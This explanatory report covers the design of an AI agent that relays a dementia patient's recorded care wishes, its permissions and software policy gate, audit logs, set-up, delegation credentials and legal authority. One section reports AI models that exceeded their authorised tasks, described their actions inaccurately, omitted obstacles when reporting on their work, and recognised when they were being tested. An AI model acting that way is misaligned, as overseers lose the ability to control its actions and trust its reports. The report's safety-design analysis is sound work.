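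Then the driver's kidneys fail, and the doctor asks whether his ventilator statement also covers dialysis. The agent refers the question to the neighbour, and tells both the neighbour and the doctor that the record contains nothing about dialysis and that the ventilator statement is the closest thing in it. Even showing them that statement suggests that it bears on dialysis. Perhaps he hated only the tube in his wife's throat and would have put up with dialysis three times a week. The neighbour can at least use his recorded reason to judge what he would have wanted.

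The estranged cousin now tells the doctor that last Christmas the driver changed his mind and wanted everything done. The doctor asks the agent if this is true. The agent can say that it has no record of a change and give the date on which the driver last confirmed his statement. It refers the question of whether he changed his mind to the doctor and the neighbour. It should not say the cousin is mistaken, since the driver may have told the cousin something he never told the agent. It may point out that treating the driver on the cousin's word would conflict with the written statement, because the driver authorised it to point out conflicts.

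The cousin asks for a copy of everything the driver recorded so he can check it himself. The agent refuses because he is not an authorised recipient, even though the subject is care planning and the agent routinely shows statements to doctors. It directs him to the neighbour.

Next, the care home's office asks the agent to pay an overdue bill, because the driver will otherwise lose his room. The agent refuses and alerts the neighbour. This result is uncomfortable because the driver had recorded that he wanted to stay in this home, so paying the bill might serve his wishes better than quoting them. The neighbour cannot draw on the driver's account either, and somebody may have to go to court. But the agent should not acquire a power over his money just because it would be useful. This needed to be settled while the driver could still appoint someone to handle his bills.

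Finally, the senior nurse asks the agent to remove the driver's daily walk from the care plan because he has got lost twice. The agent refuses and refers the question to the neighbour and the staff responsible for the plan, along with what the driver said about going outdoors. If the care plan also lists who may be told what, an agent that can edit it can widen its own permissions.

### Why adjacent use is hard to define

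The unpaid bill is an example of adjacent use. Its purpose is close to care planning, since it is a bill for care and paying it would serve a wish the driver recorded. But paying it requires power over a bank account, which has little in common with quoting a sentence to a doctor.

Participants in *Acts of Configuration* saw adjacent tasks, such as help with a will, as a way to keep their values consistent and avoid repeating themselves, not as giving the agent more authority. They excluded unrelated matters such as work. In the companion study, a 51-year-old man wanted care planning aligned with the power of attorney, the will and the funeral plan, and could imagine adding assisted suicide one day. Each item is fairly closely related to the one before it, but assisted suicide is far removed from the care planning he started with.

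A better test is whether a request needs a new power. The agent can carry out any request that fits all seven of the driver's settings, whatever the task is called, but the driver must have separately authorised any change to those settings. On this test, the bill is out of scope, however closely related its subject is.

The test still has a gap because it doesn't check the purpose of a request. Suppose a lawyer in a dispute over the driver's will persuades one of the driver's doctors to ask the agent for an old remark by the driver that the cousin never visited. The request would pass, because the driver made the remark while discussing his care, the agent would only be quoting it, and the doctor is an authorised recipient. Yet the remark would be used in the dispute rather than for the driver's care. A permission therefore has to name the purpose for which the agent may use the information.

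Giving each task to a separate agent would make the boundaries clearer, but Sim and colleagues warn that several agents may sway people by appearing to form a consensus. A family might give in because three agents agree, even though all three rely on the same sentence.

### Enforcing the limits outside the model

It is not reliable enough to impose these limits only by writing them into the language model's instructions, though that is the simplest method. TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT* gives the company's own figures for prompts it chose to be difficult, on which GPT-6.2 followed the instructions 78.1 percent of the time and GPT-6 62.5 percent. The failure rate in ordinary use is presumably lower, but an agent for the driver might have to work for years, some of the people making requests of it will want it to relax its limits,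 and he won't be able to complain.

The alternative is to let the model propose actions and have ordinary software decide whether they can go ahead. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (Medda and Gong, 2026) describes one such design, Governed Closed-loop Agent Coordination (GCAC). GCAC is meant for the daily logistics of dementia care at home, such as missed doses and unanswered referrals, and not for voicing someone's wishes, but it shows how software could enforce limits on an agent.

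In one worked example, a medication device has no record of a scheduled dose. One component logs this as a device observation rather than a missed dose, since the person may have taken the pill elsewhere or the device may be faulty. Another retrieves the care plan and any known faults. A planner, which can be a language model, then proposes a response, such as a reminder. A policy gate allows or blocks the proposal using fixed rules and contains no language model. If the gate allows it, an execution component sends the reminder, and a monitor keeps the case open until someone has dealt with it.

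The gate makes four yes-or-no checks, each worth 1 or 0, and multiplies the results:

C × R × P × Q = 1

C stands for consent and purpose, R for the roles of the people involved, P for the type of action and any approval it needs, and Q for the quality of the data. A zero for any of the four blocks the action. The estimated risk must also lie within a range set for that action. The planner ranks only the options that pass these checks, by expected benefit minus weighted penalties for possible harm, extra work and uncertainty. Because the ranking comes after the checks, greater benefit or saved labour cannot make up for missing consent.

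Medda and Gong sort actions into five levels. At A0, the agent only records events, and at A1 it may suggest or explain something. A2 covers reversible steps that the care plan already authorises, such as a reminder. A3 includes sharing a summary or starting a professional review, and needs approval from a named person. A4 covers diagnosing, changing medication, restraining someone or denying a service. The software has no tool for A4 actions, so the model cannot carry one out even if it proposes one.

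The design also divides the system's memory into four classes. Episodic memory is a running record of what was observed and by whom, which the software can add to but not rewrite. Semantic memory holds the current care plan, preferences, contacts and consents. Working memory lists unfinished tasks with an owner and a deadline, and outcome memory records how earlier tasks ended. The planner cannot alter the care plan, contacts or consents, which change only when an authenticated human approves an amendment. Each change creates a new version, and an update based on an old version cannot overwrite a newer one. The system also treats free text as data and never as instructions, so a note reading "the cousin handles everything now" would not add the cousin to the driver's contacts.

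An advocate agent would need changes to this design. Nobody can take back a disclosure, so quoting the driver's wishes to a doctor looks like an A3 action, which a named human must approve. If the hospital asks at night and the neighbour is asleep, the statement might arrive too late. While he still has capacity, the driver could perhaps sign the approval himself for a fixed list of recipients and purposes. He would also want his wishes kept apart from the rest of semantic memory, so that staff could correct a telephone number but not change a refusal of treatment.

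The gate has two weaknesses that matter here. First, it checks a risk estimate supplied by the planner, so a bad planner can make a risky action look safe, although it can't invent consent. Second, fixed rules can check who receives a message much more easily than whether the message accurately reports what the person said. To avoid paraphrase, the agent could have the model select a stored statement and other software display it word for word. The model could still mislead by leaving out a later statement that qualifies the first. Showing every statement filed under the same subject would reduce that risk but would give a busy doctor more to read.

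### What the tests of the design measured

Medda and Gong tested GCAC on 18 short scripted cases. In one, a person has withdrawn consent for a relative to be contacted, so the system must block the message. In another, no family carer is available, so it must send the task to a professional service. GCAC passed all 18. A simple control that linked each event directly to an action passed two, and another that imitated a one-off request to a language model passed one.

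The gap between 18 and two comes mostly from what the researchers left out of the controls. In 13 of the traces, passing meant handing a task to a person, keeping an unfinished task open, recording a finished one or rejecting out-of-date information. The controls had no components for any of this, so neither could have passed more than five.

The ablations, in which the researchers removed one component of GCAC at a time, are more informative.

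| Component removed | Traces passed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory | 17 of 18 | The system repeated an action when the same alert arrived twice |
| Semantic memory | 16 of 18 | It contacted a relative after consent had ended, and a recipient whose identity did not match |
| Working memory | 12 of 18 | It lost all six unfinished tasks |
| Outcome memory | 12 of 18 | It closed none of five finished tasks and reopened an old one |
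| Policy gate | 13 of 18 | It took five actions that broke the rules on consent, roles, approval or data quality |
| Version check | 16 of 18 | It accepted two out-of-date changes |

Each component prevents a different kind of failure, which is a good reason to keep them all. But the scores don't measure how important each one is. The system passed more traces without its policy gate than without its list of unfinished tasks, even though a forgotten task may be recoverable and no one can take back a private statement sent to the wrong relative.

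These results show that the software conforms to its design. Medda and Gong wrote the traces from the same requirements they built GCAC to meet, so a full score means that the parts work together as intended on the cases they had thought of. They also fixed the proposed actions in advance and used mock tools, so the test did not cover a language model misreading a situation or a nurse not answering the telephone. It involved no patients or patient data.

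Better coordination might not help patients much, even if the software worked perfectly in a real service. Medda and Gong cite a review by Howard and colleagues that found high-certainty evidence that case management, a human form of coordination, did not reduce hospital admissions among people with dementia. Medda and Gong propose first running the system in the background without letting it act, then holding an independently governed pilot that starts with suggestions and narrow A2 actions. The pilot would measure things like false alerts, safety incidents and the time that staff and families spend.

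### Do current models stay within their authority?

The need for an outside gate depends partly on how well models keep to their limits without one, and recent evidence is not reassuring. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to handle complex tasks with less human help. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* reports that, in internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

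The same model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The driver's agent would face this trade-off whenever a message went unanswered. If the ward does not reply, a very persistent agent might contact the cousin, while one that gives up too easily might leave the ventilator statement unread. GCAC handles this with a fixed sequence that people have approved, so the model does not need to improvise. The software retries a limited number of times, then uses an approved fallback, then passes the task to a named person or stops.

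OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The company's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes it as similar to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results harder to trust.

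Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which sells the models. The company's decision to hold back its own product makes the finding about GPT-6.1 more credible, since it had a commercial reason to play the problem down. Mint reports that an outside body, the UK's AI Security Institute, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to take unauthorised actions in simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

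These findings concern models working on demanding technical and professional tasks, often with powerful tools, so they don't give a failure rate for an advocate agent. The driver's agent would need only to look up statements, display them and send alerts to a short list of people. A model that tends to exceed its authority can do much less damage with those tools than with a web browser and a bank login. The designer should therefore assume that the model will sometimes try to overstep, and limit its tools and access.

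### Logs that people can question

A model's account of its own work can be wrong, so people need a separate record to check. In GCAC, every case leaves a chain of linked records. The event record holds the source, time and purpose of the information that started the case. The decision record lists the evidence and care plan version used, the proposal, the gate's verdict, the model version and whoever gave approval. The action record shows which tool ran and who received the result, and the outcome record shows whether anyone acknowledged it and how the matter ended. Medda and Gong want a service to be able to use this chain to find out why the system proposed an action, who authorised it and what happened next.

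If the neighbour wanted to know why the hospital received the ventilator statement on Tuesday, he could follow the log entries back to the doctor's question. If he asked the model instead, it would compose a new explanation, which might be plausible but wrong. The software that carries out the actions should therefore write the log, and any summary by the model should link to the entries it is based on. The log should also record delivery and acknowledgement separately, because a message can reach the hospital's computer without any doctor having read it.

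ACPAgent, the Singapore prototype, gave reasons for its recommendations, but users couldn't ask follow-up questions. Sim and colleagues want later systems to log the reasons for major changes so that surrogates and clinicians can query them. They also want these systems to specify which information may change a decision and who may supply it, and they suggest layers of detail. An emergency doctor might see only the statement and its date, while the neighbour could later read the driver's reasons and earlier versions.

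An advocate agent should log what it leaves out. Suppose the driver made two statements about ventilators and the agent showed the doctor only one. The neighbour could spot the omission only if the log listed the statements the agent had found but not shown, because a record of sent messages would not reveal it. The log should also include the requests the agent refused, since a series of them from the cousin or the care home's office might be the first sign that something is wrong.

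The log is sensitive because it contains the driver's medical history and perhaps his opinion of his cousin, so the limits on recipients and purposes have to cover it too. The cousin can reasonably ask whether a statement exists and whom he should talk to about it, but this doesn't entitle him to read the whole log.

Somebody also has to read the log. Medda and Gong assign responsibility to a human approver, a service owner, a model owner and a data steward. In the driver's case, these would probably be strangers employed by the organisations whose conduct the log records, and the neighbour may never open it. If nobody reads the log while the driver is on the ventilator, nobody can use it to stop a mistake during that time, although it can still help settle a dispute afterwards.

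## How is the agent set up while the person can still decide?

The driver's limits protect him only if he set them himself and understood what he was agreeing to. No study has tried a complete set-up procedure. In the Singapore workshops, people went through the middle part in one sitting, stating their values, working through scenarios and correcting the software. The remaining steps have to come from research on advance decisions and from work on how to verify that software is acting for somebody.

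### Can he make this authorisation?

The first step is to establish that the driver has the capacity to authorise an agent, which is a separate decision from having a heart valve replaced or appointing his neighbour. He has to understand roughly what the agent will say and to whom, and that it will be working when he may no longer be able to stop it. He also has to weigh this against simpler options, such as leaving a signed statement with his doctor.

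Understanding what the agent would do may be harder for him than appointing the neighbour, because he has known the neighbour for years and has no such history with the software. If he can appoint the neighbour but cannot follow what the agent would do, he should appoint only the neighbour. He might also understand an agent that shows his statements to his doctors but not follow the explanation of alerts. In that case, the person running the session should leave alerts out, even if he nods in agreement.

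A clinician with no ties to the company that runs the agent should assess the driver at the time of day he is most alert, and write down what he could explain. A 49-year-old man in the workshops suggested that people might start after something has happened to their health, while they are "still sound". The driver is at that point now. Starting earlier would be safer, but people put planning off even when they like the idea. Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues (2019), in *Why have I not been told about this?*, surveyed 932 people with bipolar disorder, whose episodes can take away capacity for a time. They found that 88 percent wanted to plan their care in advance, but 64 percent had not done so. The survey went to a charity's mailing list and fewer than 6 percent responded, so the 88 percent is probably too high for people with bipolar disorder in general.

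### What he has to understand

Mouchabac, Adrien and colleagues (2021), in *Psychiatric Advance Directives and Artificial Intelligence*, consider how AI might help patients write down the treatment they want in a future psychiatric crisis. They propose that patients choose whether to use AI, which kind, and what data it may use, with a checklist to confirm their understanding. They also think AI should be used only if the patient can understand how it works.

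The driver mainly needs to be able to predict what his agent will do. Requiring him to understand a language model would be too strict, since few doctors could meet that requirement either. The person running the session could ask him what will happen if his cousin wants a copy of everything in his file, or if the care home wants a bill paid. If he expects the agent to hand over the file or pay the bill, he has not understood its limits. Asking again at a second session would show whether he had understood them or was only repeating something he had heard ten minutes earlier.

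He also needs to know what information the agent will lack. This includes how much pain he will have, what treatments will exist in five years, whether he would find life with advanced dementia tolerable, and what he told a friend after the last session. Sim and colleagues want such systems to disclose these gaps and to resist pressure to act as a "fortune teller" about future medicine. The driver should also learn that doctors may not follow what he records. In Singapore, for example, care plans are not legally binding, and doctors need not follow even an attorney's instructions about resuscitation.

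His preferences may change too. In the workshops, nine of the 15 participants revised at least one setting during the session. The activities they valued stayed fairly stable, but their goals for care and tolerance for pain and cost changed more. A 41-year-old woman cut her tolerance for both pain and cost from 5 to 1 after reading the nursing home scenario. Some participants changed settings to steer the software, so not every edit reflected a changed preference. Still, people whose preferences change this much in an afternoon should expect them to change over several years of illness.

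The driver also has to consent to which data the agent can use. An agent that only repeats what he said during set-up does not need his email or social media accounts. Ten years of messages might fill gaps in the record, but he never meant the remarks in them as instructions to a doctor.

### From values to tested answers

Before asking anyone about CPR, the Singapore researchers showed a two-minute video on care planning and handed out an information sheet. A person who misunderstands a procedure cannot state a useful preference about it. The session can then move from values to concrete choices. If the driver says he hates hospitals, the next question is what he hates about them. If he then describes his wife's three weeks on a ventilator, the next question is whether he would have felt differently if her doctors had expected her to recover.

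Scenarios help because the details matter to people. Participants said the scenario's details had influenced 57 of their 75 choices, and the woman of 41 said "minute nuances" could shift her answer. But this also gives whoever writes the scenarios a good deal of influence over the answers. One remedy is to change a single fact at a time. The driver could first imagine being on a ventilator with an even chance of breathing unaided again, then with a one-in-ten chance, then with a one-in-ten chance and advanced dementia. A doctor can then check for whichever fact changed his answer.

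Rehearsal is still a weak substitute for experience. As Hindley and colleagues note, critics object that people planning for dementia have never lived through the situations they are deciding about. Someone with bipolar disorder, by contrast, may have been through several episodes and be able to say what helped last time.

When the software gets something wrong, the person should be able to correct the entry directly. ACPAgent's users could not edit its reasoning, and two participants who disagreed with it changed their own preferences. They may have noticed a mistake in their settings or adjusted their preferences to suit the software. A better system would ask the person whether the summary was wrong, the original statement was wrong, or new circumstances called for a different answer.

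The next step is to test the agent on cases it has not seen. An advocate agent passes if it finds the right statement, shows it to the right person and refuses everything else. Somebody other than the driver should write the requests, including some from the cousin and some that match nothing in the record. The driver should say what ought to happen before he sees what the agent does.

If the agent answers twenty test requests correctly in a row, its failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A hundred correct responses would lower that limit to about 3 percent, provided the test requests resemble the real ones. The driver is unlikely to have the patience for a hundred, so the person running the session would have to check most of them against the driver's settings. When the company replaces the language model, someone can rerun the checked cases, even if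 the driver can no longer judge the results himself.

### Keeping his words apart from the model's

Mouchabac and colleagues point out that directives can become outdated, and that AI can add a second problem because the preference it infers may differ from the person's real one. They worry that the inferred preference could influence a clinician who is judging whether the patient can currently express a wish, so that the real preference is never considered.

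A record with separate fields makes this confusion less likely. The driver's entry on ventilators might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question put to him | What would you want if you could not breathe on your own? |
| His first answer, word for word | "Not if I'm never coming off it. My wife had three weeks of that." |
| Circumstances he had in mind | Doctors do not expect him to breathe unaided again |
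| Model's paraphrase, with model version | Declines long-term mechanical ventilation |
| His response to the paraphrase | Rejected "long-term"; said three days would be too long if there was no way back |
| Answer nine days later, without the agent | The same |
| People in the room | A clinic nurse; no relatives |
| Source | Audio recording, with a transcript that the nurse checked |

The paraphrase is still useful for search. A doctor who searches for "mechanical ventilation" would miss "never coming off it", so the software can use the paraphrase to find the entry and then display the driver's own words. The audio is included because speech recognition can drop a "not" from the transcript.

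The drawback is that speech is untidy, and an emergency doctor has little time to sort through it. The driver could dictate a cleaner statement and sign it, which would make the wording his. His first answer should be kept below the statement, in case something was lost in the tidying.

### Witness, signature, storage and review

A human witness then confirms how the driver made the record. The witness can attest that the driver explained the agent's limits correctly, spent part of the session without relatives, and agreed to the final statements after hearing them read back. The neighbour is a poor choice because he may later have to interpret the record as the driver's attorney. Psychiatry has a precedent in the joint crisis plan. A patient negotiates the plan with the care team, helped by a third party such as a lawyer or mental health worker.

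Finding a witness is hard for someone with few people around him. But a clinic nurse can serve as the witness in an hour or two, on a date that suits everyone, whereas a surrogate has to be available whenever a crisis comes.

The driver signs a numbered and dated version. The software can also compute a hash, a short string derived from the file that changes if even one word is changed, so anyone can check whether a copy matches the version he signed.

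The record then has to reach the people who will need it. Sim and colleagues note that clinicians often cannot access care planning forms that patients completed elsewhere. The driver could leave copies with his family doctor, the local hospital and the neighbour, and carry a card listing where they are kept. Old copies can remain in use after the record is revised, so each copy should show its date and where to find the latest version. At least one copy should be on paper, because a hospital may need it when the agent's server is down.

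People tend to neglect reviews, which come last on the list, and many don't know that they can update a care plan. For the driver, a review every six months seems sensible, with an extra one after a hospital stay, a move, or the death of anyone on his list of recipients. Each review has to include a new check of whether he has capacity to make changes. If he doesn't, staff can record what he says as a new observation, but the last signed version stays unchanged.

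### Who else could shape the record?

The agent can lead the driver to state a preference that isn't his own, as it may have done in the nine ACPAgent cases where people came to agree with a recommendation that contradicted their own choice. The safeguard is to take his answer before showing him any suggestion and to ask again later without the agent. This takes extra sessions, which are tiring for someone with Alzheimer's disease. Banning suggestions altogether would remove the help with wording that some participants valued, so a reasonable compromise is to let the agent suggest wording but never a choice.

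Relatives may be both a source of pressure and the person's main help. *The Unfinished Digital Estate* (Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe, 2026), a paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, describes how older people come under pressure to hand over access to their accounts. Where tradition values filial duty, refusing can be socially unacceptable even when others suspect abuse. The usual safeguard is to hold part of the session without relatives present and give the person a private way to make changes later. But sometimes the person needs a relative there. A 47-year-old woman in the workshops often interpreted for her mother at medical appointments, so a private session for the mother would need a professional interpreter. Relatives who are left out may also be quicker to contest the result.

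Somebody with a few minutes on the driver's phone could add a statement in his name, and years later it would look like all the others. Sim and colleagues warn that people could manipulate an agent during training, and they call for audits of the training process. The record should therefore show who entered each statement and on which device, keep every earlier version, and mark each new entry as unconfirmed until the driver has repeated it in front of a witness. This delays changes, so if he changes his mind in March and the next review is in June, a doctor in April would see his old answer with an unconfirmed note beside it. Strict login checks may also lock a man with memory problems out of his own record.

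The most subtle influence on the person's choices comes from whoever runs the agent, through the order of the questions, the default settings and the choice of scenarios. An insurer might save money when people refuse treatment, while a hospital paid per procedure might earn more when they accept it. Either could sway the answers without falsifying anything. Mouchabac and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could trade a patient's interests against collective ones such as cost, and they recommend an audit committee that is open to patients. A useful audit would check whether similar people record more refusals with an insurer's agent than with a charity's, though this would mean pooling very sensitive records. An operator with no stake in treatment would be better still, but somebody would have to fund it for as long as the person lives, and it might have more trouble connecting to the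 hospital's systems.

### Shared passwords

Suppose the finished agent needs to read the driver's care plan to notice conflicts with his wishes. The easiest way would be to give it his password, which is how many people already let others act for them online. Latulipe, Dsouza and Cumbers (2022), in *Unofficial Proxies*, surveyed 42 people in Canada about how friends and relatives help older adults with banking. Those who helped through online banking often knew the older person's login details. *Beyond the 'Unofficial Proxy'* repeated the study in the United Kingdom and found such informal arrangements there too. A survey of 42 people can't establish how common the practice is, but finding it in two countries makes it less likely to be a local habit.

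Latulipe and Havens (2024), in *Password sharing is common for older adults*, say that people share passwords because banks have not given carers a better way to help. The copy of their article in Fitzhugh, a Canadian newspaper, describes trustee accounts, which give someone with a financial power of attorney complete control. That much control is far too much for an older person who only wants occasional help with bills.

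An agent that logs in with the driver's password can do everything he can, and its actions look like his. If the agent changed his care plan, the log would show that he had done it. He also couldn't withdraw the agent's access without changing the password for everyone else who used it. Flanagan and colleagues call this impersonation. They contrast it with acting on someone's behalf, where the service can tell the agent from the person. They cite the case of a congressman whose social media account promoted a candidate for his seat after he died. According to IT Brief New Zealand, an OpenID planning guide adds that unauthorised access may break the law or a service's terms even when the account holder would have wanted it.

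### Delegation credentials

A delegation credential lets the agent identify itself and show what it may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes building it on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth is the system that apps use to ask for permission to, for example, read your calendar, and OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is.

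The driver would first log in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who he is, and register his agent there. He would then sign a delegation token, a digital document that refers to his identity and the agent's. When the agent contacted the hospital, the hospital's software would check the signatures and limits before answering. The token might contain the following.

| Part | Entry for the driver |
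|---|---|
| Principal | A reference to his verified identity |
| Agent | The agent's identifier and its operator; a note that it can quote him but cannot consent or refuse for him |
| Scope | Read his care plan; send statements and alerts to his doctors, the senior nurse and the neighbour |
| Expiry | The date on which the grant ends |
| Revocation | An address where the hospital can check whether anyone has cancelled the grant |

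The note about the agent's abilities helps keep the hospital from overestimating what the agent can do. South and colleagues imagine a medical portal that treats an agent as if it could do everything a physician can. The agent cannot process video, so its diagnosis leaves out part of the evidence. A hospital could similarly mistake an advocate agent for a proxy and treat its quotation of the person as a refusal of treatment.

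In the scheme that South and colleagues describe, the driver would give instructions in ordinary language, such as "tell my doctors, but not my cousin". A language model would turn them into formal rules, and he would approve them. South and colleagues leave the reliability of the translation to future work, which is a serious gap because he can't check rules that he can't read. The test requests from earlier in the set-up would let him check what the rules do instead.

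A person losing capacity may be unable to renew the agent's authority when it expires, so it is hard to decide how long the grant should last. A six-month grant could run out just when the person needs the agent, while a 20-year grant could let a stolen credential work for 20 years. One answer is a long grant that the agent can use only through short-lived credentials, with a fresh check before each is issued. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes something similar for business transactions, where software checks the current state of an agent's authority every time someone relies on it and then issues a credential that works once. The person would also have to name somebody who may cancel the grant when they no longer can.

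Existing identity management systems fit this case badly. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) reports that they work well inside one organisation while the user is present, but may fall short across organisations or when an agent works by itself. The driver's agent would deal with a clinic, a hospital and a care home, possibly for years without his involvement. Asking him to approve each unusual request would not help either, because people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading, and eventually he won't be able to answer.

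The agent might also pass a task to other software, such as the hospital's own assistant. Each handover should narrow what the next program may do, but *AI Identity* (2026) finds no widely deployed token format that lets a hospital verify the whole chain of handovers. Until one exists, the driver's grant should forbid the agent from delegating any task.

There is also no standard way to tell an online service that a person has lost capacity, or to correct that message if it was wrong, according to Flanagan and colleagues. An OpenID Foundation working group is drafting a specification for delegated authority that covers AI agents, and the foundation's *Death and the Digital Estate (DADE) Community Group* hopes its work will lead to protocols for managing people's accounts. For now, the driver would do better to keep the agent out of his accounts. The agent could hold a copy of his signed statements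 and send them to the people on his list, and the neighbour could tell it when the care plan changes.

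## Can an AI agent hold legal authority for someone who lacks capacity?

Under current law, an AI agent almost certainly can't hold legal authority for someone who lacks capacity. Legislatures had human beings in mind when they wrote the rules on who may make medical decisions for someone else, and the general law of agency treats a computer program as a tool. The driver therefore couldn't make his software his attorney even if it worked perfectly. But he can give its records some legal weight by tying them to people and documents that the law already recognises.

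### Why an ordinary agent's authority ends

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and under that person's control. If a car owner asks a neighbour to sell the car and the neighbour agrees, the neighbour is the owner's agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American version of these rules. It summarises judge-made law, and courts often follow it, though it does not bind them.

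Under section 3.08, a principal's "loss of capacity to do an act terminates the agent's actual authority" to do it. This is because, as Meiklejohn explains in the Indiana Law Journal, agency depends on the principal being able to understand and approve or reject what the agent does. Once the driver can no longer understand the sale of his car, he can't call it off if the neighbour accepts a price that is far too low.

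The rule, like capacity itself, applies to each act separately. A person who cannot understand the sale of his flat may still be able to authorise a neighbour to buy groceries.

According to *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, the previous Restatement gave loss of capacity the same effect as death, so an agent acting in good faith could lose his authority without knowing it. Under the current version, the authority ends only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. A weekend of delirium would therefore not by itself end the neighbour's authority to sell the car. Section 3.07 has a similar notice rule for the principal's death.

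Durable powers of attorney fit an exception in section 3.08, which allows a written instrument to continue the agent's authority after the principal loses capacity, or to start it at that point. Meiklejohn reports that nearly all American states had passed statutes permitting such powers by the 1980s. Many states now use the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute on financial powers. Under the Virginia Code, whose wording several other states share, even a nondurable power still binds the principal if someone acts on it in good faith without actually knowing about the incapacity. Under the Maine Legislature's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority*, a power doesn't expire just because time has passed, unless the document provides otherwise, so one that the driver signs at 74 can still be valid when he is 84.

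For a power of attorney to stay in effect after a person loses capacity, it must be durable, and the person must sign it while they can still understand it. ElderLawAnswers' *Types of Power of Attorney* (2026), a guide for American families, warns that a general power of attorney is not automatically durable in every state, and that it may be too late to create a valid one once someone can't understand what they are signing.

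### An agent with only an account setting

Suppose the driver signs nothing. He installs a general-purpose AI agent, connects it to his email and his clinic's patient portal, and ticks a box that lets it act on his behalf. Three years later, when he can no longer make medical decisions, the clinic sends a consent form through the portal, and the agent can technically click "I agree".

The click would not be valid consent. Under section 1.04 of the Restatement, principals and agents must be able to hold legal rights and owe legal duties. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* quotes the official comment on this section, that "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". The comment classifies programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. On this view, the click is the driver's own act, with the program as his tool, and he no longer has the capacity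 to consent.

A court that treated the software like a human agent would probably reach the same result. The software's authority would end under section 3.08, because a ticked box that doesn't mention incapacity is not a durable instrument. Even a box labelled "continue if I lose capacity" would not meet the formalities for medical decisions. In New York, for example, a person appoints a health care agent by a signed and dated proxy, according to CounselStack's *Appointment of health care agent; health care proxy*, and the same section has rules on witnesses.

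It is much less clear when the software would have notice of the driver's incapacity. A letter with his diagnosis might sit in the connected mailbox for months. The software may have processed it while sorting his email, but no employee of the company that runs the software has read it. Courts would have to decide whether the company had notice. Meanwhile, the software would keep working, because a login does not expire when its owner loses capacity.

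Other people may also keep relying on the software. Under section 3.11, an agent's apparent authority can outlast its actual authority as long as a third party can reasonably believe that the actual authority continues. A doctor who has just examined the driver could not reasonably believe this, but a pharmacy that has filled orders from his account for years might. The driver could then have to pay for things nobody had authority to buy.

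An advocate agent needs much less authority than this. The Restatement's rules on actual authority concern acts that have legal consequences for the principal, such as a sale or a consent. Showing a doctor what the driver said about ventilators doesn't commit the driver to anything. But it discloses private medical information, and the company running the agent needs a lawful basis to do so. The driver should therefore sign a separate permission while he has capacity, covering disclosure after he loses it, and give his attorney the power to confirm or stop that disclosure. Privacy law would determine how far such a permission is valid.

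### Who may be appointed

In England and Wales, a lasting power of attorney can cover personal welfare, property and affairs, or specified matters within either (Mental Health Law Online, *MCA 2005 s9*, 2005). Section 10 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires the attorney to be "an individual who has reached 18". If the power covers only property and affairs, a trust corporation may serve instead.

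Software fails the first test because an "individual" in this context is a human being. For property, the alternative is a trust corporation. According to the official commentary on the Act, this means the Public Trustee, a corporation that a court has appointed as a trustee in a particular case, or one entitled under special rules to act as a custodian trustee. A company that sells AI agents doesn't become a trust corporation just by registering.

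A court wouldn't give an AI agent this authority either. It can appoint a deputy for someone who has no attorney, but *MCA 2005 s19* (Mental Health Law Online, 2005) shows the same limits on who can serve. The deputy must also consent, and it is hard to see how software could consent in a way that a court would accept.

Singapore's Mental Capacity Act follows the English model but raises the minimum age for an attorney to 21. Like the English law, it lets only individuals act as attorneys for welfare decisions, so software cannot be an attorney for medical care.

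American statutes vary by state. The Utah Code's *Power of attorney for health care* (2025), in force since January 2026, lets a person "appoint an agent to make health care decisions". Those words alone don't exclude software, but the next subsection lists when "an individual is disqualified from acting as agent", which makes little sense if agents can be something other than individuals. The Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3077 SD2* (2026), a bill, explicitly defines an agent as "an individual appointed under a power of attorney for health care". Another Hawaii bill from the same session defines "person" broadly enough to include businesses and other legal entities, so the legislature evidently could have chosen a broader term for agents.

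The rules for money are looser. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act allows any "person", including a company, to hold a financial power. This leaves room for a workaround that Powell takes from the law professor Shawn Bayern. Someone sets up a limited liability company, which is a legal person, puts software in control of it and then withdraws as a member, so that the company has no human members.

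If a court accepted that arrangement, software might indirectly gain control of the driver's bank account, but not of his medical care where the statute requires an individual. State legislatures could also prevent this by amending their company laws, as Powell acknowledges. And the driver would be trusting his savings to a company with no human member to question if the money ran out.

### What the driver can do instead

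The driver can still put his agent to use in three ways. Somebody else makes the decision in each of them.

| Use of the agent | Who decides | Who could be liable for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Its record is evidence of his wishes | The neighbour, a guardian or a doctor, depending on who has authority | That person, for an unreasonable decision; the company, for a corrupted record |
| The neighbour uses it as a tool | The neighbour, as attorney | The neighbour, for the decision and how he used the tool; the company, for a defect |
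| It advises the doctors | The doctor, unless somebody else has authority over the treatment | The doctor and the hospital; the company, for a defect |

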